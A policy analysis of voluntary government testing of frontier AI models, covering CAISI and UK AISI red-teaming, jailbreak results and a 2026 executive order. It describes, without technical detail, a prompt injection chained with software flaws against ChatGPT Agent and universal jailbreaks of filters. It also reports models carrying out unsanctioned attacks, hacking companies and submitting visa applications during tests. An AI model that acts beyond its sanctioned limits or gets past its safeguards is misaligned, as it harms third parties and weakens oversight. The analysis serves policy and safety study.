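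The order did not require Anthropic to turn off the classifier, because it runs on the company's own systems, but keeping it up to date is harder. NNSA staff can't red-team a new Claude model without using the model, so a strict reading of the order would stop the tests from which the agency learned what to put on its list. A voluntary arrangement depends on the goodwill of both the government and the company, and in this case the government put the work in doubt.

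In June 2026, NNSA announced a cloud system for secret nuclear data, built with Amazon Web Services (NNSA, 2026). The agency presented it as part of its digital modernisation, not as a place to test AI models, though it might make such tests easier to set up.

### Cyber and biological risks

The nuclear case is unusually easy because a developer can strictly filter requests for help developing nuclear weapons and lose hardly any customers. Few people have an innocent reason to ask a public chatbot for such help, and those who work on weapons for a government have their own secure systems. Anthropic had little to lose by cooperating, so its cooperation is weaker evidence than it looks that developers will follow advice about misuse.

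The easy part of the nuclear problem may not be the most important. Case Lackner and Kara consider access to nuclear material, more than knowledge, the main bottleneck for a terrorist group. The experts they consulted worried about a model piecing together public documents to find a badly protected site. A list of weapons indicators would miss much of this activity, and a regulator, a local journalist and a thief might all ask about the same documents.

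The overlap is worse in cybersecurity. Defenders and attackers both look for flaws in programs and write code to prove that they are exploitable. The difference is often who owns the computer, which a request may not show. Harmful requests are probably more common than in the nuclear field, so a larger share of the flags would be correct, but the false alarms would fall on security professionals who pay for the model to do this work. New software flaws also appear every day, so a list of indicators that took a year to prepare would be out of date by the time it was ready.

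In April 2026, Anthropic restricted public access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws, as Herzog, Berke and colleagues recount in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (2026). Limiting who can use a model avoids having to judge intent from text, but it also shuts out many honest users.

Biology falls in between. Vaccine researchers and weapon makers may need some of the same techniques, but a few topics are dangerous enough to justify strict filters, and a developer could make exceptions for laboratories it has checked. Scientists have also published far more of the relevant knowledge than in the nuclear field, so a company can hire experts to write much of the list. The government's secret knowledge would mostly add details, such as what a particular foreign programme is still trying to learn.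 Agencies can also help by testing safeguards, as the UK AISI did when OpenAI let it attack the company's biological safeguards directly.

Developers can already catch some misuse in these fields. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons (PBS News, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, 2026). The blocked attempts don't show how many others got through or how many honest researchers the filters turned away.

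The exchange of artificial test cases is the part of the method that carries over best. An intelligence agency could write realistic requests like those attackers and defenders would make, let a developer run them through its filters, and mark the results without either side revealing its secrets. For cyber and biology, the set would need thousands of benign requests, most of them borderline. This would not help with open-weight models, because users can run them without the classifier.

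## Weaknesses found by CAISI and the UK AISI, and what developers did about them

In the nuclear project, a government agency helped a developer build a new safeguard. CAISI and the UK AISI more often attack safeguards that a developer has already built, then tell the developer which attacks worked. No law requires the developer to respond. In a few cases, developers have published what they did about the findings, and these cases are some of the best public evidence on whether developers act on government findings voluntarily.

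### How the agreements work

In 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. These gave it access to new models before and after release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). Tech Monitor reported that it also planned to work with the UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to both companies. By the end of that year the two institutes had jointly conducted pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

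On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its older agreements to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. According to its list of publications, the UK AISI expanded its work with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced a partnership with Microsoft on 5 May 2026.

The American agreements are meant to support information-sharing and what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements", and to give the government a clear understanding of what AI can do. The government can gain that understanding even if the developer changes nothing.

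For GPT-5.5, from April 2026, OpenAI gave CAISI access to a version close to the one it planned to launch and another that refused fewer requests. CAISI's experts ran the cyber tests on the near-launch version and switched to the other when they met a refusal. OpenAI reported that the experts saw a marginal increase in ability over an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Results like this help a developer decide how strong its safeguards should be, but testers have to attack the safeguards to find flaws the developer can fix.

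Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the models would undergo testing in classified environments, but NIST wrote only that the agreements support such testing, so it is unclear how often it happens. Little is public about the work of the TRAINS Taskforce, CAISI's group of national security experts from other agencies. OpenAI wrote that CAISI worked with unnamed "U.S. Government partners" on GPT-5.5's biology tests, and these partners may have come through the taskforce.

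### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent is an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, including on websites where the user has logged in. In 2025, CAISI used early access to the agent to learn how it worked, then attacked the released product and found two new security flaws. Under certain circumstances, the flaws could have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on other websites, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

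CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because OpenAI's other protections stood in the way. After further analysis, the team got past those protections by combining the flaws, which were traditional software vulnerabilities, with a prompt injection. The full attack worked about half the time. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried four times would have about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once.

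CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. A legal order probably would not have produced a faster result. But action was also easy in this case because the testers had a working demonstration, OpenAI controlled the servers, and the victims would have been its own customers.

Early access helped CAISI understand the product, but CAISI demonstrated the attack only after the release. OpenAI did not report how long its customers had been exposed or whether CAISI tested the fix.

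### Attacks on safeguards against misuse

Anthropic's case concerns misuse. CAISI and the UK AISI tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters meant to detect and block jailbreaks. They did so before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, among other times, and continued after release.

The testers had far more access than a real attacker would. Anthropic gave them prototypes of the safeguards and versions of the model that ranged from unprotected to fully protected. They could read descriptions of the safeguards' design, lists of known vulnerabilities and detailed content rules. They could also see the classifiers' scores in real time, so they could tell whether a change to an attack had helped.

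Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes five kinds of result. Several involved universal jailbreaks, which work on many harmful requests without being redesigned for each one.

| What the testers found | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| Planted text that misled the classifiers | Patched the weaknesses |
| A universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges | Restructured the safeguards to address the whole class of attack |
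| Harmful requests in disguised wording | Improved detection of disguised content |
| Universal jailbreaks tailored to Anthropic's defences | Made targeted changes to the filters |
| An automated system that turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one | Was still using the result to improve the safeguards when it published |

The restructuring is the most informative response because Anthropic redesigned part of its defences over a finding it could legally have ignored. A company can patch one attack with little effort and leave similar ones open. But Anthropic didn't give success rates or repair times, or report whether the testers tried to break the new design. It also credited the findings to the two agencies together, so we can't tell how much CAISI contributed.

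The UK AISI did similar work on OpenAI's biological safeguards from May 2025, through the releases of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The two teams met about once a week. The testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers attacked it again. OpenAI received more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led it to fix the product, change how it enforced its policies or retrain its classifiers, though it did not claim that every report led to a change.

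By the end, the UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. According to OpenAI, developing a universal attack now required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so the company would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready. The UK AISI's testers could continue because OpenAI had switched off account bans for them.

Both companies learned of the findings through frequent conversations between engineers, and Anthropic kept daily channels open during critical phases. This differs greatly from an agency sending out written guidance, and probably explains much of the success. Section 704 of the Senate bill would allow the NSA to work this way, but the NSA could also meet its duty with a short document.

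### How long it takes to break a safeguard

The UK AISI measures the strength of safeguards partly by how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two unnamed models released six months apart. Jailbreaking the first took 10 minutes because a public attack already worked on it. The second required a new attack and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. OpenAI has since published the institute's results for two of its own models.

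| Published | Model | Type of misuse | Time to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Unnamed, earlier | Biological | 10 minutes |
| December 2025 | Unnamed, six months later | Biological | Over 7 hours |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Cyber | 6 hours |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Cyber | Often within hours |

The 2026 figures concern cyber misuse, which is harder to filter without blocking honest users, so they don't show that safeguards got worse. The testers' access may also have differed.

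Time is a weak measure in other ways. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK AISI's attacks, Davies (2025) called it a "pretty rough metric" and added that attackers improve as defences do. In February 2026 the institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When automation does most of the searching, the hours an expert spends are a weaker measure of how hard the search was.

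As of December 2025, the UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. Safeguards that its experts can break in seven hours offer little protection against a foreign intelligence service, though the institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

The progress was also uneven. Davies reported that one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different companies took between 30 minutes and five hours, mainly because some companies put more effort into defences. In data from a public attack competition, general ability explained only about a tenth of the differences in resistance to attack between models.

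The UK AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and that some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. It didn't name the companies or report whether it had warned them. But developers can look up these jailbreaks themselves, which suggests that a lack of information is often not what keeps them from fixing such weaknesses.

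### Releases with known or expected weaknesses

No published case seems to show a developer refusing outright to act on a finding from either agency. In some cases, though, a developer released a model before the testers were satisfied.

The UK AISI found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI provided. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it provided for checking had a configuration problem, so the UK AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI released the model without that confirmation. The launch version blocked all the verified serious cyber jailbreaks that other outside testers had found, but that does not show whether the UK AISI's jailbreak, or a close variant, still worked.

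The UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing GPT-5.6. They appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact, and some worked over long tasks such as developing exploits. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks reported to it, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). OpenAI made the models broadly available even though the UK AISI expected more testing to uncover similar jailbreaks.

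OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, so it aims to make them slow and expensive to find. It also relies on monitoring and account bans to catch attackers its filters miss, and it argues that broad access lets defenders fix flaws in their software before others exploit them. A rule that no company may release a model until the UK AISI fails to break its safeguards might have stopped every release so far.

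Under a voluntary agreement, the company that will earn money from the release decides how much remaining weakness is acceptable. The testers could persuade OpenAI to fix each jailbreak they reported, but could not make it wait for another round of testing. Another round might have mattered for GPT-5.6, because fixing known attacks was much easier than preventing new ones. Further work by OpenAI cut the success rate of the best attack found by its own automated search from 10% to zero, but the UK AISI kept finding new attacks.

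In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model of the GPT-5.6 family. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and they cover only the model's refusals, which are one layer of its defences. They also don't show how much of the improvement came from the UK AISI's findings.

### What the published cases can prove

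The ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic cases became public on 12 September 2025, when both companies published posts about their work with the agencies. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) referred readers to those posts for the details. So the companies wrote the main accounts of their own conduct, and both they and the agencies had an interest in showing that the partnership worked.

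Most of CAISI's more than 40 evaluations are unpublished, and a few successes are almost no evidence about the rest. Suppose 40 evaluations each found one weakness. Even if each weakness had only a 10% chance of being fixed, there would be a 92% chance that developers fixed at least two. At least two fixes would be practically certain if that chance were 90%. Having two successes to report is therefore about equally likely whether developers usually fix weaknesses or usually don't. The number of fixable findings is unknown, since many evaluations measure only what a model can do.

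Some of the published findings are unflattering. OpenAI published the UK AISI's pessimistic view of GPT-5.6. In September 2026, the UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It also disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations. But these publications cover what particular models did, and neither CAISI nor the UK AISI has published a count of weaknesses reported, fixed and left open.

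There is also no comparison group to show what would have happened without government testing. OpenAI might have found the ChatGPT Agent flaws itself a week later, or a criminal might have found them first. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU hours on its automated search for jailbreaks. It also hired four private testing organisations and mitigated the problems they reported before launch. The UK AISI still broke the safeguards in every round, which is some evidence that government testers add something. That evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had reported whether the private testers found the same jailbreaks.

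A developer could make that comparison with little extra work by giving government and private testers the same version for the same number of days. It could then count the serious weaknesses that only the government found and how many of those it had fixed by launch. The comparison would not show how a developer without an agreement behaves, which is harder to learn because that developer may never hear of its weaknesses.

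Companies also have motives for taking part that have little to do with fixing weaknesses. In SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), Ronald Lewis of the security company Black Duck argued that participation signals responsibility and stimulates demand for security products. The fixes are still real, but these motives make signing an agreement poor evidence that a company will accept a burdensome recommendation.

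### Reasons for confidentiality

The UK AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tests to prevent misuse. It also wrote that its trends report was meant to show general progress, not to compare particular models or developers. Classified testing further limits what can be published, because a result can reveal what the government knows. OpenAI also kept parts of its safeguards report for GPT-5.6 private because they might help attackers.

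These are good reasons to hide how an attack works, and sometimes to hide a weakness until the developer has fixed it, but much weaker reasons to hide totals. An annual count of the serious weaknesses still open at release, combined across all developers, would give an attacker nothing to use. It would also avoid ranking companies, though with so few of them, people might try to guess which were responsible for a bad figure.

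The agencies may also fear that a developer would stop sharing models if an embarrassing number became public. A drawback of relying on consent is that the public can't easily judge the arrangement, because the testers need to keep the companies willing to take part.

### A bill to write the testing into law

The AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, would make voluntary evaluations part of CAISI's legal duties. Representative Jay Obernolte and four colleagues introduced it on 18 June 2026 (U.S. Congress, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, 2026). A week later, the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 to send it to the full House. It would still need to pass both chambers.

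The House Science Committee adopted its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) with a few additions. The amendment would require the center's director to set up a process for companies to volunteer for classified or unclassified evaluations. These would cover risks to national or economic security, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The director could choose whether to publish evaluations and would gain no power to regulate.

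Information that a company gave the center would be exempt from public records requests, and the center could not publish it without the company's consent. No federal, state, local or tribal government could use it to regulate the company's related activities. These protections would remove a strong reason for companies to refuse testing. But if a company told CAISI that its filters were failing, a state regulator could not use that information to demand a repair. It is less clear whether a weakness that CAISI's own staff discovered would count as information from the company. If it did, the company could block its publication.

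The director would have to assess whether developers were adopting the center's voluntary standards, guidelines and best practices, and what was preventing adoption. Section 704 has no comparable requirement. The director's assessment would have to cover only general advice, not individual findings, and the center's required annual report to Congress would not have to include how many weaknesses developers had fixed.

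The bill would authorise $20 million a year, while Congress provided up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" for the center's responsibilities and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because the right amount was not yet clear. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the 15-person limit on technical experts the center could hire under special pay rules. Funding affects both the number and the quality of findings, because the most useful tests took specialists months of repeated work.

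SecureWorld reported that CAISI had no permanent legal basis in May 2026, and that officials had pushed out a new director, Collin Burns, after four days over his ties to Anthropic. The bill would also make the center harder to abolish, at least until the provision expired after five years, but the commerce secretary would still choose its director.

On the same day, the committee unanimously approved H.R. 9333, which would have NIST set up a voluntary programme and a national database for reporting AI flaws. These could begin to provide the missing record of weaknesses across companies, though developers could leave out flaws they had decided not to fix.

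## The 2026 executive order on early government access to frontier models

On 2 June 2026, sixteen days before Representative Obernolte introduced his bill on CAISI, President Trump started a separate voluntary scheme by signing Executive Order 14409. The order invites developers to let the government examine models with strong hacking abilities before other outsiders use them. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, says the process began with Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos. CAISI's agreements already covered early testing, but the order gives the central decision to the NSA.

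### The classified benchmark

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the treasury, defence and homeland security secretaries 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests, for measuring how well AI models can hack. A model whose abilities pass a threshold is a "covered frontier model". The NSA Director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting several officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), but doesn't need their agreement.

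It is slightly unclear whether the Director determines the threshold itself or which models have passed it. The preceding sentence is only about where to set the threshold. The difference probably matters little in practice, because whoever sets a secret threshold is best placed to judge which models are over it.

There are good reasons for the secrecy. A public benchmark could show foreign intelligence services which attacks the NSA worries about, and a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold. But the secrecy also prevents a developer from running the test itself. It has to ask the government whether its model qualifies, and it would struggle to dispute the answer.

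Only cyber capabilities count towards the threshold, so a model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was bad at hacking would not be covered. The guidance in section 704 of the Senate bill would also address weapons and surveillance.

Designation alone does not oblige a developer to do anything, and it doesn't require the developer's consent, so the NSA could presumably test a model already on sale and designate it. Designation might help defenders, because the order also directs the homeland security secretary to help groups such as rural hospitals and community banks get cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate".

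### Up to 30 days of access

Under the voluntary framework in section 3(b), a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners might include companies that run power grids or banks, which could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers get a similar tool.

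The 30 days come before the release to partners, not before the public launch. A covered model could therefore go to the government, then to the partners, and then to the public, and the order sets no length for the partner stage. The total delay could be well over a month, or close to zero if the government's tests and the partners' use overlapped with work the developer had to do anyway.

Thirty days is long enough to find many weaknesses, since the UK AISI often needed only hours to break GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards. Fixing them and checking the fixes could easily take longer. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists a review that is too short as one way the scheme could miss dangers. The scheme could also miss dangers if major developers didn't take part or if the definition of a covered model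 was too narrow.

An earlier draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days. Some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump had been expected to sign an order on 21 May but postponed the signing that day. He said he objected to some elements and did not want to weaken the United States in its AI competition with China, Traders Union reported. Industry pressure and the president's worry about China help explain the shorter period, but not why the administration settled on 30 days.

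The cut matters because companies now release models so quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April and previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June, less than 90 days later. Under the May draft, the government could still have been examining one model when its successor was ready.

The other notable change BGR found was the addition of the commerce secretary to the officials the agencies must consult. The secretary takes part through the director of NIST, which houses CAISI, so the government's most experienced civilian testers can advise on the design but do not decide which models are covered.

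### What the developer hears back

Officials are to share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", which is even looser than the duty in section 704. An official who found a serious problem and did not tell the developer could say that sharing was not appropriate.

The word "assessments" is also limiting because it refers to results from the benchmark, which measures what a model can do. A developer might learn that its model can break into a well-defended network without learning which of its filters failed or how to fix them. CAISI and the UK AISI got results by giving engineers attacks that worked and then discussing the repairs. NSA staff could do the same during the 30 days, but the order does not direct them to.

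National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, a companion document that Trump issued on 5 June, partly fills this gap. It directs several officials, including the NSA Director acting through the AISC, to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service notes that this work could include sharing information, joint testing and technical support. That would be a natural way to deliver guidance, but a general instruction to cooperate is easier to satisfy than a duty to tell a company about a specific weakness.

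### Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws

The order sets out a clearer path from finding flaws to fixing them for ordinary software. Section 2(d) directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse's job is to find and confirm software flaws, keep teams' scans from interfering with each other, and coordinate the distribution of patches.

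The White House unveiled the clearinghouse in July under the name Gold Eagle. Officials had worked with the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University on a platform where outsiders can report flaws they found using AI, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. The clearinghouse would also search for flaws itself, using closed models such as Mythos. The White House said it was already receiving reports and prioritising patches, but CyberScoop's article gives no figures for flaws reported or fixed.

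*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts called the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. That would be useful because AI can now find flaws faster than many software maintainers can fix them.

A cybersecurity lawyer warned that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by reporting flaws to Gold Eagle (Pape, 2026, *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*). A developer would have a similar worry about written guidance under section 704. Funding is another problem, because the Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

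Gold Eagle handles flaws in software rather than weaknesses in AI models, so it would have no obvious use for a report of a new jailbreak. The order sets up no equivalent body to receive reports of a weakness in one company's model, check whether other companies' models share it, and track the fix.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finalised the tests by its 1 August deadline. Rozen (2026) reports in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the news came days after Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and soon after OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face intrusion. The breaches may have made the framework more urgent, but they didn't cause it, because the order already required it by that date.

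The White House official who confirmed the news gave no immediate details about the metrics or how the government would report results. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House also would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start to use it.

In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the government had previewed it to selected companies and largely excluded smaller and open-source developers. Only companies that have read the rules can plan their launches around them. The case for keeping a benchmark secret doesn't extend to rules on deadlines, confidentiality and the choice of partners, because an attacker would learn very little from them.

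CBS News reported on 10 September that the order's text was still unpublished. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models the order covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters for the UK AISI, whose work depends on early access to American models.

There is no public list of the developers taking part, and a company that discusses the tests with the White House may not have provided a model for them. The Information reported that the White House had invited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to discuss the tests, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had visited the week before to discuss them and the company's upcoming models. A White House official said that the administration was engaging with "many more" industry partners than three labs, according to Fortune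 (2026).

The next public steps concerned a different arrangement, the industry accord of 29 September. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed this "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which focuses on independent audits and internal controls. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reported in October that an Anthropic incident in which a model under test submitted visa applications then prompted the first "action" by the administration's AI task force.

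In December, the task force and the six companies agreed on dates for the commitments. Each company is to form an internal safety monitoring team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its technical controls by 31 January 2027. These pledges are also voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The pledges could improve a company's own checks, but an auditor it hires would not normally have the NSA's knowledge of foreign threats.

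### Two releases that the government changed

The clearest cases of the government changing a release came in June, before the framework existed. Five Democratic senators described them in a letter dated 3 August, which the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026) published. The Center for American Progress adds OpenAI's account of its launch and an Axios report on how the restriction ended.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
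|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department tells Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disables both for everyone |
| 26 June | Anthropic restores Mythos 5 to some trusted partners; OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the government's request |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department fully lifts its controls |
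| 8 July | Axios reports that the administration has approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6 |

Anthropic had to disable the models worldwide because it had no reliable way to check users' nationalities in real time. The government had cited an undisclosed security concern, which it later described as a narrow jailbreak finding. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the trigger was apparently a report from Amazon rather than a formal test.

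OpenAI's launch looked more like the process in the order. The company showed the government its plans and the model's capabilities, then released the model first to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. Altman called the limited launch "bad news", so OpenAI evidently didn't want to launch this way.

No public account seems to show that the finished framework changed a later release. This is only weak evidence that it had no effect, because the framework and the list of participants are secret, and a company that delayed a launch by two weeks would not have to explain why.

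When the senators called policy "ad hoc and unpredictable", they meant these June restrictions, not the order's 30-day review. They accepted that the government might have had real security reasons to act, but worried that customers who can't predict whether an American model will stay available will switch to Chinese ones. They noted that Hugging Face had already relied on a Chinese model after the July intrusion because American models refused too many of its requests. They asked for a public framework in law and, in the meantime, for answers on the standards, the legal authority and the means of appeal.

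Members of both parties were concerned about the Anthropic case. In June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House, including Obernolte, had asked the Commerce Department for its technical evaluations and its criteria for restoring access, according to the Office of Congressman Sam Liccardo (2026).

### Whether "voluntary" is accurate

Section 3(c) supports reading "voluntary" literally. It states that nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argued that the administration couldn't lawfully have created such a requirement through this order anyway, because the order cited no statute that would allow one. Courts would quickly block an attempt to impose one this way.

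Critics on both the left and the right think the framework is not voluntary in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on 26 June that the order had established an involuntary system of pre-approval, and cited the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. The Center for American Progress called the framework "voluntary" in name only. In its view, OpenAI agreed to the government's request knowing what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier.

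The critics have much stronger evidence about whether a company can release a model against the administration's wishes than about whether it has to join the framework.

There is little public evidence that a developer has to join. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House publicly pressed Meta in June to submit its models for review. But this may have concerned an agreement with CAISI, and public pressure is a mild penalty. The Anthropic case doesn't show that the government punishes companies for refusing tests, because Anthropic had been giving CAISI early access to its models for about two years.

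Government contracts are another source of pressure. The Center for American Progress points to the Defense Department's attempt to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the two had a contract dispute. The dispute was not about testing, so it is only indirect evidence. Still, it gave other companies reason to think that refusing the administration on one subject could hurt them on others.

On releases, the critics have two good examples from a single month. Section 3(c) gives a developer little protection here because it limits only what section 3 authorises. Another part of the order preserves departments' existing legal powers, and the Commerce Department relied on export controls. The Center for American Progress called the June action a "stark contradiction" of the order. That seems too strong legally, but the practical effect on a company whose product is offline is much the same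 whichever power the government used.

The export controls may have been unlawful. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. An essay in the Harvard Law Review questions whether this rule applies to a model, because the outputs a user might obtain don't exist yet, and the department has said that potential access alone is not a release. The essay also considers whether the department could have controlled the models themselves, which looked unlikely because in May 2025 the department rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have created a category for model weights.

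Even a strong legal argument would have been little help in June, because the controls lasted 18 days and a lawsuit could easily have taken longer. Anthropic was already fighting the administration in court over the supply chain label, but it negotiated over the export controls.

The threat of a shutdown might persuade a developer to cooperate even if it thought a shutdown was fairly unlikely. If only lost days of sales mattered, a guaranteed 30-day wait would be worse than an 18-day shutdown that might never happen. But a shutdown after launch also breaks products that customers have already built on the model, and nobody knows at the start how long it will last. Early review can run alongside the developer's own testing.

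The same pressure could make optional security advice effectively mandatory. The senators asked what legal authority officials have to stipulate changes to a model, "formally or informally", including when they raise the prospect of export controls. The question isn't proof that any official made such a threat. But if the NSA recommended a filter and the developer believed that the Commerce Department might otherwise block the model, the developer would probably add the filter even if it was unhelpful. Researchers would be mistaken to count that as a success for voluntary guidance. Fixes made before June 2026, such as OpenAI's one-day repair of ChatGPT Agent, are better evidence of whether voluntary guidance works.

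### What developers get for taking part

A participating developer can learn whether the NSA considers its model covered and can help choose which partners receive early access. The order provides for confidentiality, intellectual property and cybersecurity protections while the government has the model. The Congressional Research Service says developers may also benefit from closer security cooperation with agencies. But the government may ask probing questions about the model's design, training data and test results, and its collection of these details could attract hackers.

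The greatest benefit may be the chance to hear about a problem early. If NSA staff had found the Fable jailbreak a month before release and told Anthropic, the company might have fixed it without any customer losing access. But the order doesn't promise that outcome. It doesn't specify what happens if the government still considers a model dangerous on the thirtieth day, and it gives a developer that has cooperated fully no assurance that the Commerce Department will leave its model alone.

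The order also lacks a procedure for a developer to challenge a designation or offer its own evidence. It creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a company whose secrets leaked could not sue under the order, though it might have a claim under a separate agreement. Unlike Obernolte's bill, the order does not protect a company against regulators using what it discloses.

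Outside researchers get less than they would under section 704. Officials may share assessments with them, but the order does not give researchers access to the models or a right to publish. It also does not require a report to Congress on how many models the NSA has examined or how many weaknesses developers have fixed.

The secret framework may close some of these gaps, and the administration could do much to reassure developers by publishing its procedural parts. Publication would not make those procedures permanent, because a later president could revoke the order as quickly as Trump revoked Biden's. The export-control powers that the Commerce Department used in June would also remain.

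## How the government decides which findings to share

Executive Order 14409 lets officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate", and section 704 of the Senate bill leaves the NSA Director to decide which guidance is relevant. The NSA has a conflict of interest in making these choices because it defends government networks and also breaks into foreign ones. If it finds a flaw in a program used on both American and foreign networks, a warning would protect Americans but would also take away a way for the agency to break into the foreign networks.

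Keeping a software flaw secret can cause serious harm if others learn how to exploit it. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the NSA. One exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the agency had reportedly used for years. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it, and attackers soon used the flaw to spread WannaCry, a malicious program that disrupted British hospitals. An earlier warning would have given those hospitals more time to install the patch, but the NSA would have lost any intelligence it was gathering through the flaw.

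### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

For ordinary software, the US government handles this conflict through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several agencies decide together whether to disclose a newly found flaw or keep it secret. ("Equities" are each agency's interests in the decision.) The rules are in a White House charter from November 2017. The Senate bill treats that charter as governing unless a successor replaces it. The process has five steps.

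1. Submission. The agency that found the flaw describes it, lists the affected products and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
2. Notice. The NSA, which acts as the secretariat, alerts the other agencies within one business day. They include the Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security departments as well as the CIA.
3. Discussion. An agency with an interest in the flaw has five business days to agree or object. If it objects, experts from the agencies concerned have seven business days to look for a compromise.
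4. Decision. A board of agency representatives decides by consensus if it can and by majority vote if it can't. An agency that loses may take the dispute to the National Security Council. Once the board decides to disclose, the government tries to tell the software's maker within seven business days.
5. Review. The board reconsiders the flaws it has kept every year, until the government discloses them, they become public or they stop being dangerous.

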